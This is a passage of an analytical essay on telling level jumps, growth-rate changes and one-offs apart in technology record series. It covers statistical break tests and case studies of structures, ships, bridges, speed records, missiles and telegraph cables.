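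Picking the break date from a graph is also a search. A researcher who sees a jump in a certain year and then runs a Chow test for that year has already chosen the date most favourable to finding a break. Zivot and Andrews made a similar objection in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock* to Perron's tests, which took the breaks of 1929 and 1973 as given.

A trend may have several breaks. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron as the most widely used in such cases. It can test for a fixed number of breaks, for any number up to a limit, or for one more break than a researcher has already found. A researcher can repeat the last test, adding breaks until the next is not significant, but *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) points out that this often stops too early. A burst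 of fast progress between two slow periods is especially hard to find with a test for one break, because the first and last periods look alike. The paper recommends testing first for any number of breaks up to a limit.

They also cite a result about fitting one break at a time. In many models, this method eventually finds the right dates even if there are several breaks. This is not true for breaks in a linear trend, which is what an exponential trend becomes on a logarithmic scale.

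Identifying a break also depends on whether surprises fade or last. If a metric varies around a fixed trend line, a surprisingly good year barely changes the forecast for the next one, so a lasting shift is evidence of a break. But the metric may behave like a random walk, in which every surprise permanently shifts the level. A big jump may then be an unusually big surprise rather than a break in the process. Economists call this a unit root, and Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish a unit root from a broken trend among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years. Technology may often be closer to the random walk, because people seldom forget an invention. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that have nearly the same rate of false alarms whether surprises fade or last.

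### Why record series are harder

A record series violates the assumptions behind these tests. The usual regression assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides of the trend. But an attempt enters a record series only if it beats every earlier one, so the entries are mostly lucky or unusually ambitious attempts. The timing of entries also depends on their values, because a very high record delays the next entry.

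Filling the empty years with the standing record gives a regular yearly series, but one with long flat stretches in which each year's error is almost the same as the last. Casini and Perron warn that strong correlation between successive errors can distort the tests' false-alarm rates. One-offs can also produce misleading results. In the hypothetical case where a metric leaps to 150 and stays there until the old trend catches up, a regression fitted to the flat period will show a jump in level and a fall in the growth rate, even though the underlying technology has had neither.

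Using only the years with new records leaves very few data points. AI Impacts generally requires at least two earlier points before it measures a discontinuity, which is enough to calculate the old rate but not to estimate how much the metric scatters around it. Its rule for uncertain values can also enlarge the next gain. If a record was somewhere between 10 and 12, the researchers normally enter 10, the highest value they are sure was reached, though they note the uncertainty if it matters to the next point.

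The most serious limitation for a forecaster is that the tests work poorly at the end of the series. Tests that search for a break date need enough data on each side of it. Hansen notes that they have little power near the end and recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the sample. In a series of 20 records, this means the tests can't find a break in the last three, where a forecaster wants to look.

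In 2003, Andrews proposed a test that compares the old model's errors in the last few observations with its errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. If hardly any earlier stretch fits the model as badly, something has probably changed. The test needs a long history, though. With only ten earlier stretches, the latest has roughly one chance in eleven of being the worst even if nothing has changed. A positive result also doesn't show whether the level or the growth rate changed.

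### How many later points are needed

Suppose a researcher knows the old trend exactly and has yearly data after the break. Each value differs randomly from the new trend by about 0.1 in natural logarithms, or roughly 10%. The new growth rate is 0.1 a year higher than the old one. The uncertainty of the estimated slope after n points, its standard error, is

0.1 ÷ √[n(n² − 1) ÷ 12]

The next table applies this formula and gives the corresponding uncertainty in the size of a level jump, assuming the break came one year before the first new point. The usual threshold for significance is a difference of about two standard errors.

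| Points after the break | Standard error of new slope | Slope difference of 0.1, in standard errors | Standard error of level jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.07 |

A researcher can't tell the new rate from the old one with only three points after the break. Four are just enough if the break date is known, and five are fairly safe. Six would be a better minimum if the researcher also had to search for the date, because Hansen's critical value of 12.16 corresponds to about 3.5 standard errors.

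Smaller changes in growth rate take longer to detect. A rise from 5% to 10% a year is a slope difference of 0.047. With the same scatter, that difference reaches two standard errors after seven yearly points and 3.5 after nine.

A small jump followed by faster growth can also fit the first few points about as well as a larger jump alone. Suppose the first three points are on average 0.4 above the old trend in natural logarithms. A jump of 0.4 with no change in growth would give leads of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A jump of 0.2 with growth faster by 0.1 a year would give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. These differ only in the first and third years, and only by 0.1, the size of the ordinary scatter. By the tenth year, the second path would be more than twice as high as the first. A forecaster with three points may therefore know the average lead quite well but not which path the metric is on.

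These calculations assume that the old trend is known exactly and that errors are independent from year to year, so the numbers are minimums. With real data, a researcher's conclusion can change repeatedly. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* looks for a slowdown in Canadian labour productivity since 1990 and finds mixed evidence. The conclusions vary considerably from year to year as statisticians revise the data and more observations arrive after the supposed breaks.

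A longer time span improves a slope estimate more than extra readings do. With three points spaced ten years apart, the slope can be estimated ten times as precisely as with three points spaced one year apart, although the date of the break remains very uncertain. Monthly readings with the same independent scatter would need about 26 points, or just over two years, to match the precision of five yearly points spread over four years. Taking readings twelve times as often would therefore only halve the wait, which limits how quickly a forecaster can confirm a change in growth rate, even in a field with frequent new results, such as AI.

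## Which explanation fits tall structures, bridges and ships?

No single explanation fits all the tall structures, bridges and ships. The first skyscrapers began a period of faster growth without a clear jump, while the George Washington Bridge was almost entirely a jump. The Great Eastern was a one-off, and the Eiffel Tower was close to one. For the first great pyramid, the earlier data are too sparse to show whether height jumped or had already been growing faster for a century or two.

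### The pyramids

The tallest known structures grew from 5 to 13 metres between about 10,000 and 4000 BC, or 0.016% a year. The next record was the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, built around 2650 BC. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 9,860 years. It took only 1,350, so Djoser was about 8,500 years ahead of trend.

Egyptians then built four taller pyramids in quick succession. Meidum reached 91.65 metres about forty years after Djoser, and the Great Pyramid reached 146.5 metres about fifty years after that. Height grew by 0.96% a year up to Meidum and by 0.94% a year from there to the Great Pyramid, roughly sixty times the old rate. The dates are uncertain, so the close match between these two rates may be luck. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* ignores a 12-year discontinuity from another of these pyramids because of the same uncertainty.

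At the pyramid-era rate, height would go from 13 to 62.5 metres in about 165 years, and the gap in the data before Djoser is eight times as long. The heights fit two accounts equally well. Faster growth could have begun around 2800 BC, with intermediate structures missing from the record, in which case Djoser's pyramid was no jump. Or faster growth could have begun only with Djoser, in which case nearly all of the 8,500 years are a jump.

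A better figure for the earlier record wouldn't settle which explanation fits. The 13-metre structure is the Anu Ziggurat, in what is now Iraq, and Grace notes that the temple on top looks about as tall as the ziggurat itself. If the true height was 26 metres, Djoser was about 1,800 years ahead of trend, and 93 years of growth at the pyramid-era rate would account for the gain. Meidum is easier to explain. Its lead of about 1,000 years doesn't require a second jump, since the later pyramids kept up the same pace.

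Growth then stopped. According to Grace, nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and no structure was more than 20% taller than the pyramid until the Eiffel Tower. If pyramid-era growth had continued, Egyptians would have reached the Eiffel Tower's 300 metres by about 2480 BC.

A forecaster in 2650 BC who predicted a much faster growth rate would have been right for the next ninety years and badly wrong after that. Over millennia, the pyramid age looks more like a level jump. Between the Great Pyramid and the Eiffel Tower, record height grew by an average of 0.016% a year, the same as before the pyramids. But that match depends on ending the period with an exceptionally tall tower, since the average from the Great Pyramid to Lincoln Cathedral was only 0.002% a year.

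### The Eiffel Tower

The Eiffel Tower of 1889 was about 9,450 years ahead of the earlier trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures then standing. Both figures are measured from the 169.3-metre Washington Monument of 1884, so they differ only because the earlier growth rates differ.

A straight line between the height records of 10,000 BC and 1884 rises by 1.4 centimetres a year. The Eiffel Tower raised the record by 130.7 metres, or about 9,450 years of progress at that rate. An exponential curve between the same two points would put the tower about 1,900 years ahead.

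The height of the tallest standing structure can fall as well as rise. Several of the tallest medieval spires had been lost, so nineteenth-century churches could set new records without matching Lincoln Cathedral's old height. From St Nikolai in Hamburg in 1874 to the Washington Monument ten years later, the record rose by 22 metres, or 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, the Eiffel Tower's gain would have taken 59 years. It took five, so the tower was about 54 years ahead of the trend.

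Four records in ten years are weak evidence for a trend, but they are a better guide to what builders of the 1880s could do than an average that includes the Stone Age. The long average also makes trivial gains look like large discontinuities. For example, Beauvais Cathedral in France beat the previous standing record by about 2 metres in 1569, and AI Impacts puts it 138 years ahead of trend.

The Eiffel Tower is best described as a near one-off. Nobody built anything taller for 41 years, until New York's Chrysler Building passed it by only 19 metres in 1930. The Empire State Building reached 381 metres the next year. At 2.2 metres a year, the old trend would have reached 300 metres in 1943, so the tower's record ended 13 years too early for a strict one-off. But the buildings that passed it were office buildings, which had been growing taller on their own trend.

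Most of the Eiffel Tower's height gain over the Washington Monument was a jump, although the faster growth that followed gives some support for a change in rate. From 1889 to the Burj Khalifa in 2009, the tallest freestanding structure gained an average of 4.4 metres a year, twice the rate of the 1870s and 1880s. If this faster growth had begun as soon as the Washington Monument was finished in 1884, it would have added only 22 of the tower's 131 extra metres by 1889. The later growth also came from other kinds of structure.

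### The first skyscrapers

Buildings differ from other structures in having floors where people live or work. The height record for buildings rose from 140 metres in 1221 to 167.5 metres in 1889, about 4 centimetres a year. The Singer Building in New York then reached 187 metres in 1908, and the Metropolitan Life Tower, also in New York, reached 213 metres in 1909. AI Impacts puts these two buildings 383 and 320 years ahead of trend, respectively.

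These large leads came from modest gains in height. From 1908 to 2004, the record rose by an average of 3.4 metres a year. At that rate, it would have risen from 167.5 metres to the height of the Singer Building in under six years and to that of the Metropolitan Life Tower in under fourteen. The buildings came 19 and 20 years after the 1889 record, so a change in growth rate in the mid-1890s is enough to explain both without a jump. The AI Impacts method therefore counts a clear rate change as two large discontinuities.

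The new rate was uneven. Record height rose by about 8.5 metres a year between 1908 and 1931, then by 1.8 metres a year until 2004. Even the slower rate was more than forty times the rate in the centuries before 1889. The Empire State Building, which was ten years ahead of the trend in buildings, came at the end of the fast period and kept the record for about forty years. A forecaster who took its lead as a sign of faster growth would have been wrong.

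### The Burj Khalifa

Dubai's Burj Khalifa, completed in 2010, is 828 metres tall, 319 metres taller than the previous tallest building, Taipei 101. At the old rate of 3.4 metres a year, this gain would have taken 95 years. It took about five, which put the building 90 years ahead of the old trend.

Its lead is much smaller against other records. Among freestanding structures it is 32 years ahead, because Toronto's CN Tower had reached 553 metres in 1975. It isn't a discontinuity in the series that includes masts held up by cables, one of which was 629 metres tall by 1963.

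Nothing taller has been completed since. The likely successor is the Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, which is planned to be about 1,000 metres tall. Kim (2026) reported in *Future world’s tallest building about to hit major construction milestone* that it had reached 484 metres and 121 floors in October 2026. In early December, TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* reported that it had not yet reached 500 metres. The project's structural engineer expects it to reach its full height around the end of 2028.

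If the Burj Khalifa is a one-off, the old trend will not catch up with it until about 2099. If it is a level jump, records should keep rising by about 3.4 metres a year from 828 metres, which would put the record at around 880 metres by now. The lack of a new record in sixteen years is only weak evidence against a level jump, because the Empire State Building went unbeaten for much longer while the long-run trend continued.

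There is not yet enough evidence to tell which explanation fits the Burj Khalifa. If the Jeddah Tower is finished at 1,000 metres in 2028, that would rule out the explanation that the Burj Khalifa was a one-off. The record would have risen by 9.6 metres a year since 2010, nearly three times the old rate, but one later building is not enough to distinguish a jump in level from a change in growth rate. Tall buildings may instead have entered a faster period in the late 1990s. From Malaysia's Petronas Towers in 1998 to a 1,000-metre tower in 2028, the record would have risen by an average of 18 metres a year.

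By the AI Impacts method, the Jeddah Tower might not count as a discontinuity. The record height grew by an average of 6.3 metres a year from 1908 to 2010, including the Burj Khalifa's jump. A 1,000-metre building in 2028 would be about nine years ahead of that trend, and one five metres taller would be more than ten years ahead.

### The Great Eastern and the Royal Navy

The Great Eastern, a British iron steamship launched in 1858, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. Three years earlier, the Royal Navy's largest ships were nearly as big as the largest merchant ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the Great Eastern 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in the Navy's largest ships by tonnage, here an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead by weight.

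The exponential trend of 0.43% a year in tonnage is an average over more than two centuries of naval growth. Tonnage was growing faster than that by the 1850s. At the average rate since 1839, 1.4% a year, the Great Eastern's lead falls to about 129 years.

A curve that keeps accelerating fits the naval data better. AI Impacts found that 1 divided by the cube of tonnage falls in roughly a straight line, reaching zero in about 1869. This makes tonnage a hyperbola:

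T = [k(1869 − t)]^(−1/3)

T is tonnage, t is the year and k is a constant. The growth rate on this curve is 1 ÷ [3(1869 − t)], which is 0.33% a year in 1769 and 3.3% a year in 1859. As t approaches 1869, both the growth rate and the predicted tonnage grow without limit.

On the hyperbolic trend, the Great Eastern is only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in weight. Eleven years is the highest possible score for tonnage, because the curve predicts ships of every size by 1869. A ship a thousand times as large would have scored the same, so the low figure doesn't show that the Great Eastern was almost ordinary. The curve also stopped working soon afterwards, since ships did not become infinitely large.

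The hyperbola is more informative about the naval ships, because all eleven discontinuities in their tonnage disappear when measured against it. Most of the eleven probably reflect one gradual rise in the growth rate rather than separate leaps. The most likely exception is the Warrior of 1860, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, which was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend. Iron probably allowed a sudden increase in size, because the longest wooden warships were already straining under their own length.

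Nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until the Oceanic in 1899. The Celtic passed the Great Eastern in gross tonnage in 1901, and the Imperator passed it in passenger capacity in 1913. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the Great Eastern's lead at about 40 years, based on how long other passenger ships took to match its length.

Merchant ships overtook the Great Eastern in about a tenth of its 416-year lead, because other ships began to grow roughly ten times as fast. Naval tonnage rose by about 4% a year between 1855 and 1876. At that pace, it would have passed the Great Eastern around 1900, very close to when merchant ships did. At the old rate of 0.43% a year, catching up would have taken until about 2270.

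The Great Eastern was a one-off jump, although growth in ship size also sped up around that time. Growth of 4% a year would have made the largest ship about 13% bigger between 1855 and 1858, but the Great Eastern was six times as big as the largest ship of 1855. Faster growth therefore explains very little of its lead, which disappeared as ordinary ships caught up.

### Bridges

A bridge's span is the distance between two neighbouring supports. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses the longest span, rather than total length, because builders with more money can add spans more easily than they can lengthen them. Technique should therefore matter more for span length than for height or ship size.

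The record for bridge length grew by about 8 centimetres a year before 1826 and by almost 11 metres a year from then until 1998. The growth rate changed greatly, but there is no clear turning point. The Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales, which opened in 1826, was 146 years ahead of the old trend but only 39 metres longer than the previous record, set nearly 400 years earlier. At 3.8 metres a year, the average rate over the following century, that gain would take about ten years, so a jump isn't needed to explain it.

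The Great Suspension Bridge in Switzerland followed in 1834, with a span of 271 metres. That was 95 metres more than the longest span eight years earlier, and the new growth rate accounts for only about 30 of those metres, so this seems to have been a jump within a period of faster growth. The oldest case, Tibet's Chakzam Bridge of 1430, is 2,230 years ahead of the trend. We cannot tell which explanation fits it, because the trend is based on very few data points and other long bridges of its time may be missing from the record.

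The George Washington Bridge in New York is the clearest leap. When it opened in 1931, its 1,067-metre span was almost twice the previous record, set two years earlier, and 132 years ahead of trend. Growth since 1931 has averaged about 2.8 times the old rate in metres, but two years at that faster rate would account for less than four of those 132 years.

The next table compares later records with two continuations of the trend from 1826 to 1929. One adds 3.8 metres a year, and the other adds 1.1% a year.

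| Year | Bridge | Span (m) | Old linear trend (m) | Lead (m) | Old exponential trend (m) | Lead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | George Washington | 1,067 | 571 | 496 | 577 | 85 |
| 1937 | Golden Gate | 1,280 | 594 | 686 | 617 | 107 |
| 1981 | Humber | 1,411 | 760 | 651 | 1,015 | 39 |
| 1998 | Akashi Kaikyo | 1,991 | 824 | 1,167 | 1,231 | 62 |
| 2022 | 1915 Çanakkale | 2,023 | 914 | 1,109 | 1,615 | 25 |

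The lead has more than doubled in metres since 1931, which suggests that the jump also began a period of faster growth. But it has shrunk by more than two-thirds in percentage terms, so on that scale growth has been slower than before. It is hard to choose between these trends because, as AI Impacts points out, the record is not close to either linear or exponential. A level jump is the best description, since the gain lasted and growth sped up afterwards on only one of the two scales.

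The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan was 56 years ahead of trend by the AI Impacts method, and progress after it was also slow. Its record lasted 24 years, and the Turkish bridge that broke it is only 32 metres longer. As with the Burj Khalifa, there are too few later records to classify the jump.

### Means and desire

Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, has suggested that many advances in structure height and ship size came mainly from someone having the means and desire to build something huge with materials and methods that already existed. If so, a leap shows how far below the technical limit builders had been working, but is little evidence of how quickly that limit was rising.

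If a leap came only from one patron's ambition, the next record should also take longer, because it depends on another patron rather than on builders improving on a new technique.

| Record | Gain over the previous record | Wait for the next record | Margin of the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 89% | 6 years | 20% |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | 77% | 41 years | 6% |
| Great Eastern (length), 1858 | not quite 100% | 41 years | 2% |
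| Burj Khalifa, 2010 | 63% | at least 16 years | 21%, if the Jeddah Tower reaches 1,000 m |

Of the first three leaps, the bridge's record lasted 6 years and the other two lasted 41. Larger leaps take longer to beat, but these three were broadly similar in size. Korzekwa's explanation would predict the difference if technique mattered more for the bridge, though four cases can't establish a rule.

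There is independent evidence that it did. Grace describes a new theory behind the George Washington Bridge, which held that the weight of a long deck helps keep it steady. This let the designer, Othmar Ammann, make the deck much thinner. The span was about 350 times the deck's thickness, compared with the usual 60. Demand mattered too, since the bridge joins New York City to New Jersey and was the busiest road bridge in the world in 2016.

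The Great Eastern also needed new techniques, including an iron hull, but a lack of demand best explains why it remained such an outlier. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, intended it to carry 4,000 passengers from Britain to Australia without refuelling. There was never enough traffic on the Far Eastern route, so the owners used it on the Atlantic instead. According to AI Impacts, its first voyage there earned $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. When a rock tore open the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. Other shipowners had little reason to copy it until there were more passengers and larger docks.

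Money has also set the timing of the Jeddah Tower. Gulf News' *Is Jeddah Tower on course to become the world’s tallest building?* reports that work began in 2013, stopped in 2018 because of financial and contractor problems, and resumed in 2025. The contractor's project director told Kim that the observation deck was originally designed as a helipad 18 years ago. Engineers were therefore planning a tower of this kind before the Burj Khalifa opened, and a forecaster who tracked only engineering would have expected it much sooner. The director also said that the upper part will need structures nobody has built before, so technique matters too.

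The pyramids may be the most extreme example. Egyptians built to 146.5 metres in the 26th century BC, and the record stood for almost four millennia. It is hard to believe that nobody in that time could have added a few metres. More likely, few rulers wanted to spend so much on height, and those who might have wanted to had other uses for the labour.

Demand can also produce steady growth if many customers keep wanting more. Larger warships carried more guns and were harder to sink, so the Royal Navy always had a reason to outbuild its rivals, and its tonnage record kept rising for more than two centuries. The Great Eastern's owners had no such rival, and the ship ended its working life laying telegraph cables.

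## Which explanation fits records of speed and altitude?

Speed and altitude records contain real jumps, changes in growth rate, and mixtures of the two. Land speed grew very fast for a period that began without a jump, while airspeed jumped and then grew faster. The biggest jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic came from telegraphs, aircraft and missiles, which were already faster than ships or planes years before they could cross an ocean.

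### Land speed

John Cobb drove a car at 394 mph in 1947, and nobody beat that for sixteen years. In August 1963 Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in Spirit of America, a three-wheeled car with a jet engine. More jet cars followed in October 1964, and by November 1965 Breedlove had reached 601 mph. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record's pace of increase rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, though the second figure covers only the thirteen months from October 1964.

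The first jet car was about 14 years behind trend when Breedlove set a record in it in 1963. Between 1898 and 1947, the land speed record had risen by an average of 7.3 mph a year. Breedlove beat the 1947 record by 13 mph, a gain that would have taken less than two years at that rate but took sixteen.

The largest step of the fast period came in October 1964, when Breedlove went from 469 to 526 mph in two days. That step equalled just under nine years of progress when measured against a single straight line through all the records, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity relative to that line.

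Dividing the series into several shorter lines produces four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The first two are jet-car records from October 1964, which look far ahead because the line before them was almost flat. The other two came three weeks apart in 1997, when Andy Green drove the British jet car ThrustSSC at 714 and then 763 mph. They also followed a slow period that began in 1965.

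Even the result for the single line depends on how many runs the drivers made. They set five new records in October 1964, and AI Impacts measured each step separately. If the list gave only each year's best speed, it would jump from 407 mph in 1963 to 537 mph in 1964, about 21 years ahead of the single line.

The burst did not change the long-run pace of the land speed record. If the record had kept rising by 7.3 mph a year after 1947, it would have reached 526 mph in November 1965 and 759 mph in October 1997. The jet cars made up for the lost years and took the record 74 mph above that trend by November 1965, but progress then slowed, and by October 1997 the record was within 5 mph of the trend again.

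Green's record still stands, according to The Straits Times' *JCB chase hydrogen land speed record with digger engines and world's fastest*. The old trend line would now be at about 970 mph. Green returned to record attempts in 2026 with a hydrogen-powered car, but AP's *Driver who broke the sound barrier attempts another land speed record in Utah* (2026) gives the car's top speed in practice as 368 mph, less than half the outright record.

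### Airspeed

The official airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year from 1903 to 1955. In March 1956 a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it from 822 to 1,132 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts this jump 19 years ahead of the previous trend and gives a new rate of increase of 129 mph a year until 1965.

The Delta 2 broke the previous record after only about six and a half months, so faster growth had little time to add to its lead. Growth of 129 mph a year would account for about 4 of the 19 years. Even that is too high, because AI Impacts measured the new rate from the 1955 record and so included the jump itself. Growth averaged 103 mph a year between the Delta 2's 1,132 mph and the 2,070 mph of an American Lockheed jet in May 1965. That rate accounts for about 3 of the 19 years, and the other 16 come from a jump of roughly 250 mph.

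Airspeed therefore made a real jump and then grew much faster than before. The Delta 2 did not cause most of that later growth, though. American and Soviet jets set nearly all the records that followed, the first only 21 months later. According to The Engineer, the Delta 2 never became a production aircraft, although its design influenced the French Mirage III fighter and Concorde.

If nobody had flown the Delta 2, the record would have gone from 822 mph in 1955 to 1,208 mph in December 1957, when the Voodoo, an American fighter, reached that speed. This would have been a 22-year discontinuity, with about two-thirds of it due to the faster growth rate. A single research aircraft therefore changed the series from mostly a rate change to mostly a jump.

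The Engineer also reports that Fairey had finished the design in 1949 but delayed the prototypes to give priority to a naval aircraft. This delay doesn't explain the jump, because the Delta 2 would have beaten the existing record by even more if it had reached the same speed earlier.

The official list also leaves out some faster flights. In November 1947 Chuck Yeager flew the rocket-powered Bell X-1 at 891 mph, a speed that no official record exceeded until 1956. The X-1 took off attached to a larger aircraft, and the list only covers aircraft that take off under their own power. Such a rule can keep a fast technology out of the list until it qualifies.

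### How a late entrant produces a jump

In threshold entry, a fast-improving technology enters a record series late because it first had to meet another requirement, such as range. Grace proposed this explanation for the first non-stop transatlantic flight. A short calculation gives the size of the resulting jump.

Suppose the technology that holds the record, the incumbent, improves by a units a year. A challenger improves faster, by b units a year, and overtakes the incumbent at time c, when both have the value L. At a later time t, the incumbent has reached L + a(t − c) and the challenger L + b(t − c). If the challenger first qualifies for the record at a later time q, the record then jumps by

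(b − a)(q − c)

and afterwards grows at the challenger's rate, b. Dividing by a gives the jump in years of progress at the old rate:

(b/a − 1)(q − c)

If an incumbent gains 1 unit a year, a challenger gains 6, and the challenger qualifies for the record ten years after overtaking, the record jumps by 50 units, or 50 years of progress at the old rate. If the challenger qualifies before overtaking, the record follows the incumbent until the challenger overtakes it at time c and then follows the challenger, so the growth rate changes without a jump.

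The formula is the same as for a rate change hidden in a gap between two data points, except that the wait to qualify replaces the gap. With threshold entry, however, people could have measured the challenger throughout the wait.

Threshold entry produces a jump and a change in growth rate at once, so it may explain part of the link Grace found between the two. The faster growth lasts only as long as the challenger keeps improving, which may not be long.

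Jet cars are close to the case without a wait, because they entered the land speed series at 407 mph, only slightly above the incumbent, and the line bent. The rules for recognising records nearly made this bend look like a jump. The car-racing federation at first refused to recognise Breedlove's 1963 record because the car had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. In December 1964 it agreed with the motorcycling federation on a single record for all wheeled vehicles. If a list included jet cars only from that date, its record would rise from 403 mph, set by a wheel-driven car in July 1964, to 537 mph. Measured against a single trend line from 1898, this would be a discontinuity of about 24 years.

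### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Between 1841 and 1909 ocean liners raised the record speed for passengers crossing the Atlantic from 11 to 26 knots, or 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of trend.

Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of 30 mph in 1903. This is 26 knots, about what the fastest liner averaged six years later. A lead of about six years would have been too small to count as a discontinuity even if the aircraft could have crossed the ocean at that speed. It flew only a few hundred feet at a time, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles.

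Aircraft therefore overtook ships by 1903 but did not qualify until 1919, 15.5 years later. In that time they gained 80 knots, or 5.2 knots a year. The formula gives a jump of about 77 knots, equal to 346 years of progress by ships. Adding the initial six-year lead gives almost exactly the published figure.

That match follows from arithmetic alone, because the aircraft's rate of improvement comes from the 1919 flight. The official airspeed records provide an independent check. In September 1913 a French racing aircraft flew at 127 mph, or 110 knots. Aircraft had therefore exceeded the speed of the 1919 crossing nearly six years before it, but they still lacked the range to make it. This is strong evidence for threshold entry.

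The flight also began a period of faster growth. From 1919 to 1945 the record for crossing the Atlantic rose by an average of 6.9 knots a year, about thirty times the rate for ships. The growth was uneven, and the record had reached only 138 knots by 1937. AI Impacts finds four more discontinuities after 1919, each equal to between 19 and 25 years of progress at the previous rate. The last two are the supersonic airliner Concorde in 1973, at 1,035 knots, and the American SR-71 spy plane in 1974, at 1,569 knots.

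The data show no new records for the fifteen years before Concorde, so AI Impacts checked whether a missing flight could explain the jump. In 1979, an airliner of a type dating from 1965 set the record for crossings below the speed of sound. Even if an airliner had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

The date of the SR-71's crossing is a bigger problem, because the aircraft had entered service in 1966. If it could have made the same crossing then, there would have been one jump of about 59 years in 1966 instead of two jumps in the 1970s, and Concorde would never have held the record. The timing of both jumps may therefore depend more on when somebody attempted the crossing than on when the technology was ready.

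### The intercontinental missile

Aircraft carried the fastest military payloads across the Atlantic until the Soviet Union tested the R-7 missile in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the previous record as 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. The researchers were unsure of the R-7's average speed, but thought it was at least 5,000 knots and probably about 10,000. At 10,000 knots, the missile would have been about 500 years ahead of the trend.

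Its exact speed hardly matters, because a ballistic missile must travel very fast to go that far. It has no power for most of its flight, so it moves like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile that leaves the ground at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is v/√2, so

horizontal speed = √(gR ÷ 2)

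For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's estimate of 7,000. Even the slowest missile that could cross that distance would have been about 350 years ahead of the trend in aircraft speeds. AI Impacts calculated that a missile slow enough to be less than 100 years ahead would have landed within 300 km of its launch site.

In this simple model, a rocket with a range of only 4.5 km matches the Constellation's speed, so rockets became faster than transatlantic aircraft long before they could cross the Atlantic. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket reached a height of about 175 km. Launched at the same speed but at 45 degrees, a rocket would travel about 350 km at a horizontal speed of 2,500 knots, almost nine times the Constellation's speed in 1945.

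The width of the ocean determined how fast rockets had to go, and the jump was the difference between that speed and the speed of aircraft. Faster progress in rocketry would have made the jump happen earlier without making it much larger. If aircraft had reached thousands of knots first, there would have been no jump.

Someone who followed only ships in 1914, or only aircraft in 1950, would have missed the jump that came next. Records of the competing technology gave plenty of warning in both cases. By 1914 racing aircraft were four times as fast as liners, so the main uncertainty was when one could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. Aircraft range doubled about once a year between the first flight of 120 feet in 1903 and the crossing in 1919. People clearly considered a crossing possible, because the *Daily Mail* newspaper had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight, though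 it suspended the contest during the war.

Grace makes the same point about the missile. A forecaster who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted a jump once rockets became fast enough for intercontinental range. The size of the jump was easier to predict than its date, because physics determines the minimum speed for that range. But these examples were chosen in hindsight, and a rival technology that stalled before it qualified for the record would not appear in it.

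The R-7 missile did not begin a period of growth. AI Impacts did not extend the series past 1957, because modern intercontinental missiles seem not much faster than the first ones may have been. At the old rate of 18 knots a year, aircraft would not match the missile's speed until about 2480. The R-7 is so far a one-off in the record series, but unlike the Great Eastern, it had many successors with similar performance.

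### The telegraph cables

Ships carried every message between Europe and North America until August 1858, when engineers completed the first working transatlantic telegraph cable. The average speed of a 140-character message rose from about 14 knots to 455. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this jump 2,085 years ahead of trend.

The gain was large only for short messages. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When information flows became fast* (2018). At that speed, a ship would have been faster only for messages longer than about 3,400 words.

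The first cable failed within weeks. According to Conversable Economist, an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. A record series still shows 455 knots as the best value until 1866, but messages went back to travelling by ship for those eight years.

Lasting service began in July 1866 with a cable that carried a short message at about 35,000 knots. AI Impacts puts it 1,335 years ahead of the past trend. That is a smaller lead than the first cable's, even though the gain in knots was 79 times as large, because the first cable had raised the average past rate from 0.2 to about 26 knots a year. Measured against the old rate for ships alone, the second cable would have been about 165,000 years ahead.

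Threshold entry fits the telegraph well too. People already used the telegraph on land, and it was much faster than any ship, but it could not carry messages to America until there was a working cable across the Atlantic. AI Impacts expected a jump to be more likely in transatlantic message speed than in message speed generally, because technologies that work only on land or over short distances cannot cross the ocean.

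All four events behind the large, robust jumps in the Atlantic series look like threshold entries. Crossing an ocean is an unusually demanding entry requirement, so these jumps are probably more common in a collection with three Atlantic series than in technology as a whole.

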